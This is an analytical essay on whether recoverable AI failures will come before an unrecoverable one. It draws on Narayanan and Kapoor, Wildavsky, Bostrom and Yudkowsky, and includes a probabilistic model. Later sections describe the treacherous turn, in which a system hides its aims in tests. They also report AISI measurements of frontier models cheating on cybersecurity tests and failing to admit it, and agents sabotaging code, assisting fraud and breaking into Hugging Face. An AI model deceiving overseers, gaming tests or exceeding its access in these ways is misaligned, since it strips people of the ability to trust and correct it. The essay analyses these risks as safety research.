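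These figures are all more than a year old, and they measure different things. Whether an AI failure is recoverable depends mostly on how much people let AI do without checking it. A million doctors who ask AI for a second opinion can each ignore a bad answer, but a single system that runs a power grid unsupervised could do far more damage, and it would hardly show up in a survey of adoption.

The AI Futures Project also describes a failure that did not lead to the response Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. In July 2025, an updated version of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The owners of the imaginary paperclip robot redesigned it, but Grok's failure, which was public and recoverable, hardly interrupted its use.

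Gradual adoption also does little to slow AI's use in the military and inside AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified and it has its own dynamics. AI companies face little regulation internally and can use their newest systems immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor worry less about this because they think most risks arise when people deploy AI. But in the joint statement they agreed that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. There might be no period of small-scale public use before such a failure.

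### Preparing before the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose resilience, which for them means taking steps before harm occurs that will limit the damage, rather than simply waiting for accidents. They take the idea from Marchant and Stevens and, like them, think that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are hard to establish before people use it.

They divide such measures into four groups. Three would help whatever AI turns out to be:

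- protecting democratic foundations such as a free press
- building the capacity to respond, for example through technical expertise in government
- direct measures such as early warning systems, incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group includes promoting competition and releasing AI models openly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these measures to help if AI is a normal technology, but warn that the measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

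Governments could adopt all of these measures without a disaster, so to that extent adaptive optimism does not depend on one. But most of the measures limit damage or help people notice it, and these work only if people are still able to respond. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react to effects nobody can foresee instead of trying to prevent all harm.

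Narayanan and Kapoor do consider an unrecoverable failure. They write that an AI company could become so large that its carelessness "might take down civilization with it", for example if its AI agent controlled almost every consumer device and destroyed data on a vast scale. They propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful. This is a sound way to limit accidents, but it has to be in place before the failure.

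### What would prove them wrong

Their most important concession, in a footnote to the guide, is that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They do not expect such self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie in the outside world, and a better technical design would not remove them. But they say that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". In that case, the learning process they rely on might also fail completely, with little time to replace it.

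The joint statement gives a clearer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. They do not expect this, but the three *AI 2027* authors who signed the statement gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its development.

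By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were treating self-improvement as a subject for research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) announced a new organization that will measure progress toward it, partly to get early warning of AI's effects. They still think human and organizational change will set the pace, and write that resilience, now the most neglected defense, "must become central". In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected AI agents' papers on open-ended research questions. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. A warning from such a test would harm nobody, so it is a better basis for learning than an accident.

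### Releasing weaker systems first

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, turned a similar idea into a policy it calls iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that because AI often works out differently in practice than in theory, the company should release less powerful systems, learn from what happens and adapt. One reason he gave was to minimize situations in which people have only one chance to get it right. He added that OpenAI would change its plans if the dangers of releasing systems came to outweigh the benefits.

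Altman acknowledges the danger of an unrecoverable failure and offers a way to reduce it. The policy works if stronger systems fail in roughly the same ways as the weaker ones before them, and only for failures that happen after release. Company staff use a new model before its release, so an accident inside the company could happen before the public does any of the learning that Altman describes.

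Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, takes a similar view of technology in general. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) he argued that people should be free to try new inventions unless someone can make a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that society can deal with any problems later. This is reasonable for most inventions, because a faulty one harms a limited number of people and the courts can compensate them. But past experience cannot prove that a failure with no survivors will happen. The case would have to rest on theory and small experiments, and Thierer warns against basing policy on hypothetical worst cases.

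### The same hope among people who fear AI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has warned for years that people could lose control of AI. In early 2026 he described a private conversation with the head of an AI company. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the executive thought the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because it would get governments to regulate AI.

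The story is secondhand and the executive is anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what AI companies believe. In Russell's telling, the executive called a survivable disaster the best outcome available, but did not predict that one would come first. Russell himself asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk in advance. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, does predict such a disaster. He warned in November 2026 that a Chernobyl-style catastrophe was only a matter of time (Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). Even if he is right, the disaster may not lead to good rules.

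Some AI safety campaigners also count on warning shots. They expect AI to cause a small disaster before a very large one, and think the small one will convince the public that the campaigners were right. Others in the movement find it callous to hope for a disaster, and doubt that one would persuade the public. They imagine an AI system that controls hospital equipment killing several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have lost interest or settled on another explanation.

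These critics argue that a warning shot persuades only people who already understand the danger well enough to recognize it. Campaigners would therefore have to do most of the persuading beforehand, whether or not a disaster comes. The critics' example of a successful warning is ChatGPT, which hurt nobody when it appeared but surprised people who had believed computers could not hold a conversation.

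### Three strengths of the premise

The claim that AI's early failures will be survivable can mean at least three things. From weakest to strongest, they are:

- **Some will be recoverable.** At least some serious AI failures will leave people able to respond.
- **Recoverable ones will come first.** Before any unrecoverable failure, there will be recoverable ones that reveal the same danger.
- **Unrecoverable ones will not come.** No AI failure will ever destroy a society's ability to correct it.

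The weakest version of this assumption is very probably true but gives little protection, because a country could recover from many accidents with medical software and learn nothing from them about AI systems that seek power. The strongest version would make the dispute unnecessary, because every mistake would leave a chance to correct it. Most of the people discussed here need the version in between to be true.

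| Who | What they expect | Premise they need | How they hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Bad systems fail in small uses, and outside defenses limit later harm | Recoverable failures come first | Argued for from gradual adoption, with military AI left out |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Tests give early warning of self-improvement | A warning comes first, though it need not be an accident | Stated as an aim of their research |
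| OpenAI | Each release teaches the company how to handle the next | Recoverable failures come first | Stated as an aim and argued for |
| Thierer | Society corrects most harms after they appear | Recoverable failures come first, unless someone can show a serious danger beforehand | Mostly silent |
| Russell's unnamed executive | A large disaster makes governments regulate | Recoverable failures come first | Stated as the best case, not as a forecast |
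| Campaigners who count on warning shots | A small disaster wins public support | Recoverable failures come first | Often assumed without argument |

Nobody in the table claims that an unrecoverable failure won't happen. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, because they think limits outside AI systems can stop those systems from gaining too much power, but they say people have to maintain those limits. In their view, as in OpenAI's, people have to work to prevent an unrecoverable failure, partly by learning from earlier failures.

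Even if survivable failures come first, people still have to learn from them. An optimist about AI therefore has to show both that early AI failures will be survivable and that people will respond to them better than they did to the warnings at Davis-Besse and Bhopal.

### Whether a speculative risk can wait

Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason for putting less weight on the worst outcomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Catastrophic misalignment means that an advanced system causes disaster by acting against the intentions of its developers or users. They call a risk speculative if we do not know whether it is really zero and more observation or research could settle the question.

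Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk of the asteroid YR4 hitting the Earth with the risk of nuclear war. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements answered the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 percent, however, most of the uncertainty is about how the future will unfold, and further observation is unlikely to remove it.

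The AI Futures Project argues that AI risk is harder to estimate than the risk of nuclear war but is not a different kind of risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16 percent and a quarter were above 40 percent. Two groups of skilled forecasters gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed tenfold. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leaders plan to invade Taiwan soon, could also change the estimate for nuclear war.

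It also argues that the distinction would be dangerous even if it were valid. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. One group saw that cases were growing exponentially and expected a pandemic. The other trusted past experience, in which the worst scenarios seldom happen, and saw too many unproved assumptions in the forecast. Waiting for proof did harm because the virus kept spreading in the meantime. The AI Futures Project admits that someone could cite scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The pandemic shows that uncertainty is no reason to act as if a danger were absent, though it does not show that speculative fears are usually right.

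Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer point by point, writing in the guide that the reply "mostly talks past us" because the two sides disagree even about what they disagree on. The best answer is in their original essay, where they never advise governments to ignore speculative risks. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it inferred that advice. Narayanan and Kapoor want research that would reduce the uncertainty and measures that would help whether or not the danger is real. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies".

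They differ on measures that could themselves do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limiting who can build powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies, so acting as if the danger were real could make other dangers worse. They also point out that estimates of AI risk rest on personal judgment and often differ by orders of magnitude. These are good reasons to be careful with drastic measures, but weaker reasons to give the risk a low priority.

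If the true risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 10 percent, the risk to plan for is 5 percent, the average of the two. Research may later show which figure is right, but until then the uncertainty is no reason to treat the risk as zero.

The asteroid example also depends on the order of events, because astronomers could measure YR4's path years before it could hit anything. Tests like those Kapoor and colleagues are running might give similar early warning about AI, if they reveal a dangerous ability before anyone relies on a system that has it. The AI Futures Project wants to prepare for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. In that world, the catastrophe itself could be the observation that settles the question.

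## Why trial and error fails when an error cannot be undone

People who get only one chance to handle a risk cannot use the method that made most technologies safe, which is to build something, watch it fail and build it better. The political scientist Wildavsky defended that method in *Searching for Safety* (1988), but his defense assumes that most errors stay small or local. His critics are mostly concerned with dangers where a single error might be neither.

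### The case for making mistakes

Wildavsky argues that the same things bring both safety and harm, and that people can find out how much of each only by using them. He called the opposite policy "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until someone guarantees that it will do no harm. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, he said the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and people improve later ones by learning from use of the first, so blocking the first generation also prevents that learning.

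He also explains how a society can survive so much failure. Under his "rule of sacrifice", the whole stays stable because its parts take risks and some fail. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, an approving review of the book, describes very large numbers of people who each venture a little into the unknown, and some of them fail. If one company's boiler explodes, for example, other companies survive and can learn from it.

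Trial and error works only if failures stay confined to parts of the system. Wildavsky acknowledges this in passages quoted in Short's critical review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). He recommends sampling the unknown "in small doses" and says backups spread risk only if one part can fail without its backups failing too. Short considers that caveat crucial because one failure can set off others in large systems with closely connected parts.

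Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner had stated the condition more plainly in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978). They wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. But they added that the disasters people can imagine are potentially limitless, so a society could exhaust itself preparing for ones that never come. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky proposed guarding only against the most likely or most dangerous evils. He opposed banning nuclear power but would have wanted to limit it if it had looked likely to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several energy sources can cope when one fails.

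According to Short, Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* favors prevention only where people can predict a danger well and also know what to do about it. If they lack either kind of knowledge, it recommends relying more on resilience. That is reasonable when a wrong guess means losing a factory or a crop, but it is bad advice about a danger that could destroy the capacity to respond, because the resilience might not be there afterward.

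Wildavsky also argues that because society keeps getting safer even as people introduce new hazards, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short responds that scientists and governments produced some of that improvement by looking for hazards in advance, and that the natural world may be approaching a level of damage from which it cannot recover. The safety record Wildavsky relies on is also selective, since it can include only failures that people survived.

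Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure each year, and after each failure engineers fix a flaw and halve that chance. After four failures, the risk is below 1 percent a year. But if the first failure is unrecoverable, engineers never get to make a repair, so the risk stays at 10 percent a year until that failure happens. The chance of avoiding it for ten years is about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power).

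### Accidents that nobody can rehearse

Reactor engineers had faced this problem well before Wildavsky wrote his book. In *Hypotheticality and the New Challenges* (1973), Wolf Häfele argued that they could not learn reactor safety by trial and error. He designed reactors himself and thought many of his opponents' statements were wrong and even harmful, but he accepted that their concern had some basis.

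Engineers can keep adding backups to every safety device until the calculated chance of failure is as small as they like, but they cannot bring it to zero. Newton's laws govern a falling apple, but predicting where a particular apple will land requires measuring its position and motion. Nobody can measure all such details for a reactor, and engineers traditionally discover the ones they missed when a machine breaks. Häfele wrote that the consequences of a reactor breaking would reach too far: "Every country is too small for that", and eventually perhaps the globe is too.

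Reactor engineers therefore test the parts separately, such as the pressure vessel, the control rods and the pumps. To draw conclusions about the whole plant, they have to make assumptions about how the parts will affect one another. They can test larger assemblies to find out, but the results then apply to fewer other cases. A test of a complete reactor shows little more than that one device worked at one time and place. Häfele used the term "hypotheticality" for the situation of people who have to argue about the remaining risk but cannot run the experiment that would settle the argument.

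Häfele's substitute for trial and error was formal debate. In American licensing proceedings, designers had to answer their opponents by a deadline, before officials with the power to decide. After several rounds, the two sides usually moved closer together. Häfele and other designers had tried to reach the same conclusions beforehand by thinking hard and consulting individual officials, but found that this worked less well.

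A hearing can expose bad reasoning, but it is less likely to reveal a fault that no participant has thought of. Three Mile Island, for example, had a license when its operators mistakenly cut the flow of cooling water.

That accident also shows that Häfele's argument is about what people should accept, not what they can survive. Nobody would choose to learn from a meltdown, but American regulators did learn from one, and Japan could still hold inquiries after Fukushima. Even severe reactor accidents have been recoverable. The argument better fits his example of nuclear war, because armies had always learned to use new weapons by fighting with them and could not learn nuclear war that way.

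### Precautions that leave room for error

Regulators found a way to combine caution with learning. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) set out to explain why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. Morone and Woodhouse had several reasons to expect trial and error to do badly. Some trials expose the whole planet at once, and some damage lasts for centuries, as when chemicals seep into groundwater. Evidence of harm can also come late. It took about 25 years to accumulate for the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. American companies were also using more than 60,000 chemicals, too many for anyone to watch closely.

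Trial and error worked better for pesticides than expected. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, and by the 1890s advisers were telling growers to wait until after blossoming to spray. By the 1920s, so much arsenic had built up in some orchards that new trees would hardly grow, which encouraged research into replacements. When insects became resistant to DDT, scientists looked for chemicals that broke down faster. These errors did a great deal of harm, but there were always people left to notice it, and they had time to change what they were doing.

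When an error looked too dangerous, regulators controlled the conditions in which it could happen. The best example is recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that it would create new epidemics. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research agency, prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, through both physical barriers and the use of organisms that were unlikely to establish themselves outside the laboratory. Scientists then deliberately tested worst cases, concentrating on the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. As tests and experience proved reassuring, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, until it had dropped all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

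This method combines precaution with trial and error. The restrictions protect people from the worst errors, and smaller errors and deliberate tests show whether to tighten or loosen the restrictions. OpenAI's policy of releasing weaker systems first partly resembles this method, but the NIH started with prohibitions and lifted them only as evidence came in.

The method works best on dangers that people can contain and test. Large reactors were harder to contain and to test. From the mid-1960s regulators no longer assumed that a containment building would hold in every accident, so they relied more on preventing meltdowns. A deliberate meltdown would have taught them little, because a core can melt in many ways and each test would show only one. People could neither contain nor test threats to the atmosphere. Acting on scientific theory, the United States banned most aerosol sprays that threatened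 the ozone layer, but no country had gone beyond research on the greenhouse effect when Morone and Woodhouse wrote. They also admit that luck contributed to the good American record, and that some of the harm might still be to come.

Researchers can confine an AI system and test it, as the NIH required for altered bacteria. But a deceptive system might behave better because someone is testing it, a difficulty that gene splicing did not raise.

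### Failures that allow no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to humanity as a whole. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom argued that people's habits of dealing with risk come from long experience of wars, epidemics and accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, all of which left most of humanity alive to adjust. He concluded that the reactive approach of waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for an existential disaster. People would have to foresee such a disaster and bear the cost of preventing it.

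Trial and error fails almost by definition when an error cannot be undone, because nobody can learn from an existential disaster after it happens. But people may learn about one beforehand from smaller events, as epidemiologists learn about pandemics from limited outbreaks. How much they can learn depends on how closely the small events resemble the large one.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, Wiener (2016) explains why people tend to neglect such risks. Societies can overcome a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, because they see the damage and learn to cooperate. A tragedy of the uncommons is a rare catastrophe that people misjudge and mismanage because they can recall no example, huge numbers of victims leave them numb, and the law deters too little. The threat of damages, for instance, is a weak deterrent if the disaster would close the courts. Wiener therefore expects experts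 to worry about these risks more than the public does, whereas the reverse is often true of familiar dangers.

Wiener argues that the best case for precaution against rare catastrophes is the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty. A risk can have either feature without the other. A doctor may be very unsure what a new skin cream will do, but can find out from a small trial, and a rash heals. Astronomers can estimate roughly how often very large asteroids strike the Earth, but nobody would learn anything from one that killed everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor put less weight on catastrophic misalignment partly because it is speculative. By Wiener's test, that matters less than whether anyone could learn from the first case.

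In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must get AI alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He thinks researchers could solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts, much as they solve other hard problems.

He also does not deny that they can practice on weaker systems, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over, because some problems will appear only in systems strong enough to be dangerous. A system too weak to defeat its overseers has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, and it may lose that reason as it grows stronger. Similarly, Häfele's engineers could test a pump but had to assume how it would behave in an accident they could not stage.

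Bostrom's conclusion follows from his definition of existential risk, but Yudkowsky's depends on whether an AI system could become that powerful and whether experience with weaker systems would be a poor guide to it. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's argument and reject Yudkowsky's.

### What counts as unrecoverable

Extinction is unrecoverable on any definition. Other failures are harder to classify, because people can survive a failure and still be unable to correct it. If humanity permanently lost control of AI, everyone might be alive and investigators might establish exactly what had gone wrong, but nobody would have the power to act on their findings. If people lose control of a system for a week and then shut it down, the failure was recoverable, but they could not have known that during the week. The system might also correct the failure itself, but people would have no control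 over whether it did.

A regime that used AI to entrench itself is harder to classify. Many dictatorships have ended, though often slowly, because rulers die, soldiers refuse to fire on crowds, and foreign powers intervene. If machines replaced soldiers and informers, some of these could no longer bring a regime down. The country's citizens might then be unable to recover, but foreigners could still study the failure and change their own laws. If the regime ruled the whole world, there would be no foreigners to learn from it. Bostrom counts a repressive world government among existential risks even though people would survive under it.

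A disaster could also leave most people alive but destroy the governments, laboratories, courts and power supplies they would need to respond. Such a society could not investigate at first, but it might rebuild. West Germany and Japan had working governments again within a few years of 1945, with a lot of outside help. After a worldwide disaster, there would be nobody outside to help. If the AI system that caused the damage had stopped, the survivors might have decades to rebuild, though much of the evidence would be gone. If it was still running, or if anyone could build another, a second failure might come before they understood the first.

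These cases suggest a practical test: whether, after a failure, somebody with the power to correct it can do so before it becomes permanent or happens again. The answer depends on the damage, who is asking, how much time they have, and how well they have prepared. A country with paper records, spare transformers and a reliable way to shut down data centers could recover from a failure that a country without them could not. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend can therefore make some failures recoverable, as long as people build it beforehand.

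### Objections to the argument

Defenders of trial and error can reply that large technologies rarely fail all at once. A valve sticks or a pump breaks, and engineers learn from it long before they lose a whole plant. People use AI in millions of separate jobs, so most of its errors should be local too.

This is a good reply if the failures are independent, which was Wildavsky's condition. But copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and therefore the same flaws. A million copies doing a million jobs may therefore amount to one large trial rather than a million small ones. Wildavsky's answer for energy was variety, and Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to keep any AI company from becoming too powerful has a similar purpose. But variety helps less if competing companies train their models on similar data with similar methods.

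Another objection is that the idea of a "first critical try" assumes a sharp line between safe and dangerous systems. AI improves in steps, different abilities arrive at different times, and many systems exist side by side. A system might try to escape control and fail, which would warn everyone, though how likely that is is a separate question. But the problem remains even if the line is blurred, because if AI keeps improving faster than people's defenses, some system will be the first that people cannot stop, and they may not recognize it in time. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that defenses outside the system can keep up.

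The word "first" may also be misleading, because every later system of that strength would have to be safe too. If ten such systems each had an independent 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all ten were safe would be about 60 percent. Success with the first could improve those odds if it helped people check the others.

A rule against irreversible harm, however, can forbid almost anything. Wildavsky points out that to prove no harm will occur, people have to rule out one hypothetical after another, and he quotes the social scientist Herbert Simon's remark that "inaction is also action". Häfele gives the example of solar power. Getting 100 trillion watts from sunlight, at 20 watts per square meter, would require covering 5 million square kilometers, about 20 times the area of West Germany. He thought this might alter rainfall and eventually the global climate, and nobody could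 test it in advance. Someone who rejected nuclear power because its worst accidents were untestable would therefore have to reject solar power on that scale too. Wiener also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

Part of the answer is to limit the rule to accidents that would end a society's ability to correct itself. Every fatal accident does irreversible harm, but very few go that far, and the narrower rule would not have restricted the steam engine. Even this rule cannot be absolute, because someone can always describe a way for caution to end in ruin. A world that halted AI research might, for example, lack the medicine it needed in a later pandemic. People therefore have to compare how likely such outcomes are.

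Wildavsky argued that analysts who weigh the chance of each outcome by how severe it is should not then "be conservative", because that counts the severity twice. He is right if their analysis includes every loss. But an analysis that counts only deaths and damage leaves out the later mistakes that people can no longer correct. It would rate two disasters that each killed a million people as equally bad, even if only one left its survivors permanently unable to change their laws.

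## How likely it is that warnings come first

Most people who expect societies to learn from AI's failures rely on recoverable failures coming before an unrecoverable one. Nobody has measured how likely that is, but a small model can show what it depends on. The numbers in the model are illustrations, not estimates.

### A model with two kinds of failure

Suppose that serious but recoverable AI failures happen at random at an average rate of s a year, and unrecoverable ones at a rate of u. The chance that the first failure is unrecoverable is then u/(s + u). If recoverable failures are ten times as common, with s at 0.5 and u at 0.05, that chance is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

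A recoverable failure protects people only if they learn from it. Let q be the fraction of recoverable failures that lead to rules that remove the danger. If q is 0.2, a failure leads to such rules once every ten years on average, and the chance that a catastrophe comes first is u/(u + qs), or about 33 percent. Four steps have to succeed after people survive a failure, so q can be this low even if each step has a 67 percent chance of success.

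The result changes little if lessons build up over several failures, as they did for the language rules that followed seven aviation incidents, instead of each failure being a separate chance to learn. If an effective rule always took exactly five recoverable failures, the chance of an unrecoverable failure before the fifth recoverable one would be about 38 percent.

Rules also take time to write, and the major ones after the four historical disasters took up to a little over two years. The economist Li Gan (2026) sets out the standard arithmetic in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − exp(−H). Over two years without a rule, the risk is therefore 1 − exp(−2u), or about 10 percent. If this delay follows the first effective lesson, the overall chance of catastrophe rises from 33 to about 40 percent.

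The answer depends heavily on u, and estimates of it vary widely. The AI Futures Project has suggested, as an example, capping each leading company's existential risk at 1 percent a month. According to Gan, that adds up to about 11 percent over a year, so even one company at the cap would be more than twice as dangerous as the model assumes. The AI Futures Project's worked example gives a 75 percent chance of losing control over 18 months of unrestricted development, which implies an average u of about 0.92. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology might put u at 0.001 or lower.

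### When the danger grows

A constant u is unrealistic if AI keeps becoming more capable. Gan divides the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from having a dangerous system in use, and it accumulates for as long as the system remains. Step hazard comes from building a more capable system whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on how far capability advances, however long that takes. While legislators work on a rule, people face only the state hazard if development stops, but both if it continues. In Gan's main scenario, the danger from the most capable system would be about 57 times a ceiling of roughly 1 percent a month unless safety research reduced it.

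Even much slower growth changes the results. If u starts at 0.05 and doubles every year, the risk over the first two years is about 19 percent instead of 10. If the same two-year delay begins three years later, the risk is about 82 percent. A legislature that acts as fast as Congress did after 2008 would then be far too slow.

The table gives the chance that catastrophe comes before an effective lesson, leaving out the delay. Unless a row lists a different value, s is 0.5, u is 0.05 and q is 0.2.

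| Assumption | Catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|
| Every recoverable failure teaches an effective lesson (q = 1) | 9% |
| One in five does | 33% |
| Recoverable failures are ten times as common (s = 5) | 5% |
| Unrecoverable failures are very rare (u = 0.001) | 1% |
| One company stays at the proposed monthly cap (u = 0.12) | 55% |
| The AI Futures Project's worked example is right (u = 0.92) | 90% |
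| u doubles every year | 73% |
| u and s both double every year | 33% |

The last row supports the optimists. If more capable systems cause more recoverable failures, and people keep learning from the same share of them, growth in capability does not change how likely a warning is to come first. Frequent small failures would help even more. But people may learn less from each failure as failures become routine, and a higher s does little good if q falls with it.

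### Gradual and sudden gains

The model assumes there is time for recoverable failures to happen. The AI Futures Project estimates that, at full speed, AI would take about 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at nearly everything. If s is 0.5, the chance of no serious recoverable failure in those 18 months is about 47 percent. People would still have what they had learned from weaker systems, but they might get no warning from dangerous ones.

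AI capabilities have also appeared suddenly. The legal scholar Noam Kolt collected early examples, including a model that failed completely at logic and math questions, then got almost all of them right after its developers trained it for longer. Kolt also points out that people observe only the abilities they test for, so a system may be able to do more than anyone knows. When abilities appear suddenly or go unnoticed, past harms are a poor guide to the worst future ones.

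However, a sudden gain on a math test is not a sudden gain in power over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption still applies, though much less to systems that companies use internally.

### Whether small failures resemble large ones

Rates are useful only if the failures they count are related. If only half of the recoverable failures in the model involve the same danger as the unrecoverable one, the chance that catastrophe comes before an effective lesson rises from 33 to 50 percent.

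Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last moment, so any disaster that serves as a warning will almost certainly come from a much weaker system.

Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI with the Apollo program. In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed Apollo 1's three crew members. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line in the cabin, which was full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the engineers could learn from the fire because their design was already close to working, and that AI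 companies are nowhere near that point.

History gives the optimists some support. The incident at Davis-Besse followed almost the same course as the later, more serious accident at Three Mile Island. Small failures predict large ones when the same mechanism produces both. That could be true of AI as well, because training that rewards a system for appearing to succeed might produce cheating in a weak system and something much worse in a strong one. Researchers who found and fixed the cause of the cheating would then learn something about the greater danger.

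### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a scenario in which small failures mislead people. Automated vehicles and other systems have accidents, but smarter systems have fewer of them, so people reasonably conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Developers then build a far more capable system, test it in a closed environment, and let it out because it behaved perfectly there. But it had cooperated only because it was too weak to do anything else. Once it is strong enough to succeed, it makes what Bostrom called the treacherous turn and acts on its real aims without warning.

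In the model, a dangerous system that waits before causing harm adds to u but not to s. Its good record is no evidence of safety, since it would pass the same tests as a safe system. This is the worst case for anyone who relies on early failures as warnings, because visible failures would become less frequent as the danger rose.

But the system has to do several difficult things. It must have aims that conflict with its developers', understand that revealing them would lead people to change it, hide them in every test, and judge correctly when it can act on them without being stopped. A system that can do only some of this will probably give itself away or act too soon. Companies build systems in a range of strengths and run many copies of each, so one that deceives badly could well appear, and get caught, before one that deceives well exists.

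Current systems certainly do not hide everything. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, published measurements in July 2026 of how often models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. An automated monitor read each model's reasoning and actions and marked any that went outside the permitted scope. All five models cheated, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported. The rates, over 475 runs each, were:

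- GPT-5.4: 14.1 percent
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6 percent
- GPT-5.5: 11.4 percent
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1 percent
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8 percent

Other failures have been just as visible. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as agents. That same summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These incidents are evidence against the view that AI systems would behave perfectly until they took over, and they suggest that s, counting minor failures, is already high.

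Cheating caught on tests is weaker evidence about the systems that matter most. A model loses little if it is caught cheating on a test, so it has little reason to be careful, but a system planning to take control would have strong reason to avoid detection. The count also omits any cheating the monitor missed, so AISI calls its figures lower bounds. According to CyberScoop, the models often failed to acknowledge their cheating, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them.

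Changes in the measured rate of cheating may eventually be more informative than the rate itself. CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to capability, and that the researchers attributed it to training methods. If more capable models were already hiding more of their cheating, their measured rates would probably have been lower. But the five models were fairly close in ability, which limits the comparison. A future fall in the rate would also be hard to interpret, because better training and better concealment would both lower it.

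### Whether slowing down helps people learn

If an unrecoverable failure might come before any warning, it seems sensible to adopt AI slowly and learn more before relying on it. Economists who have modeled this choice disagree, mainly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024, first circulated in 2023) models an economy that can switch each of its sectors to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, the disaster arrives at a fixed rate, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. People learn by waiting, because the longer nothing happens, the less likely it is that a disaster is coming.

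In one numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance that one is coming falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and about 3 percent after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to give it up, and the yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to adopt the technology everywhere.

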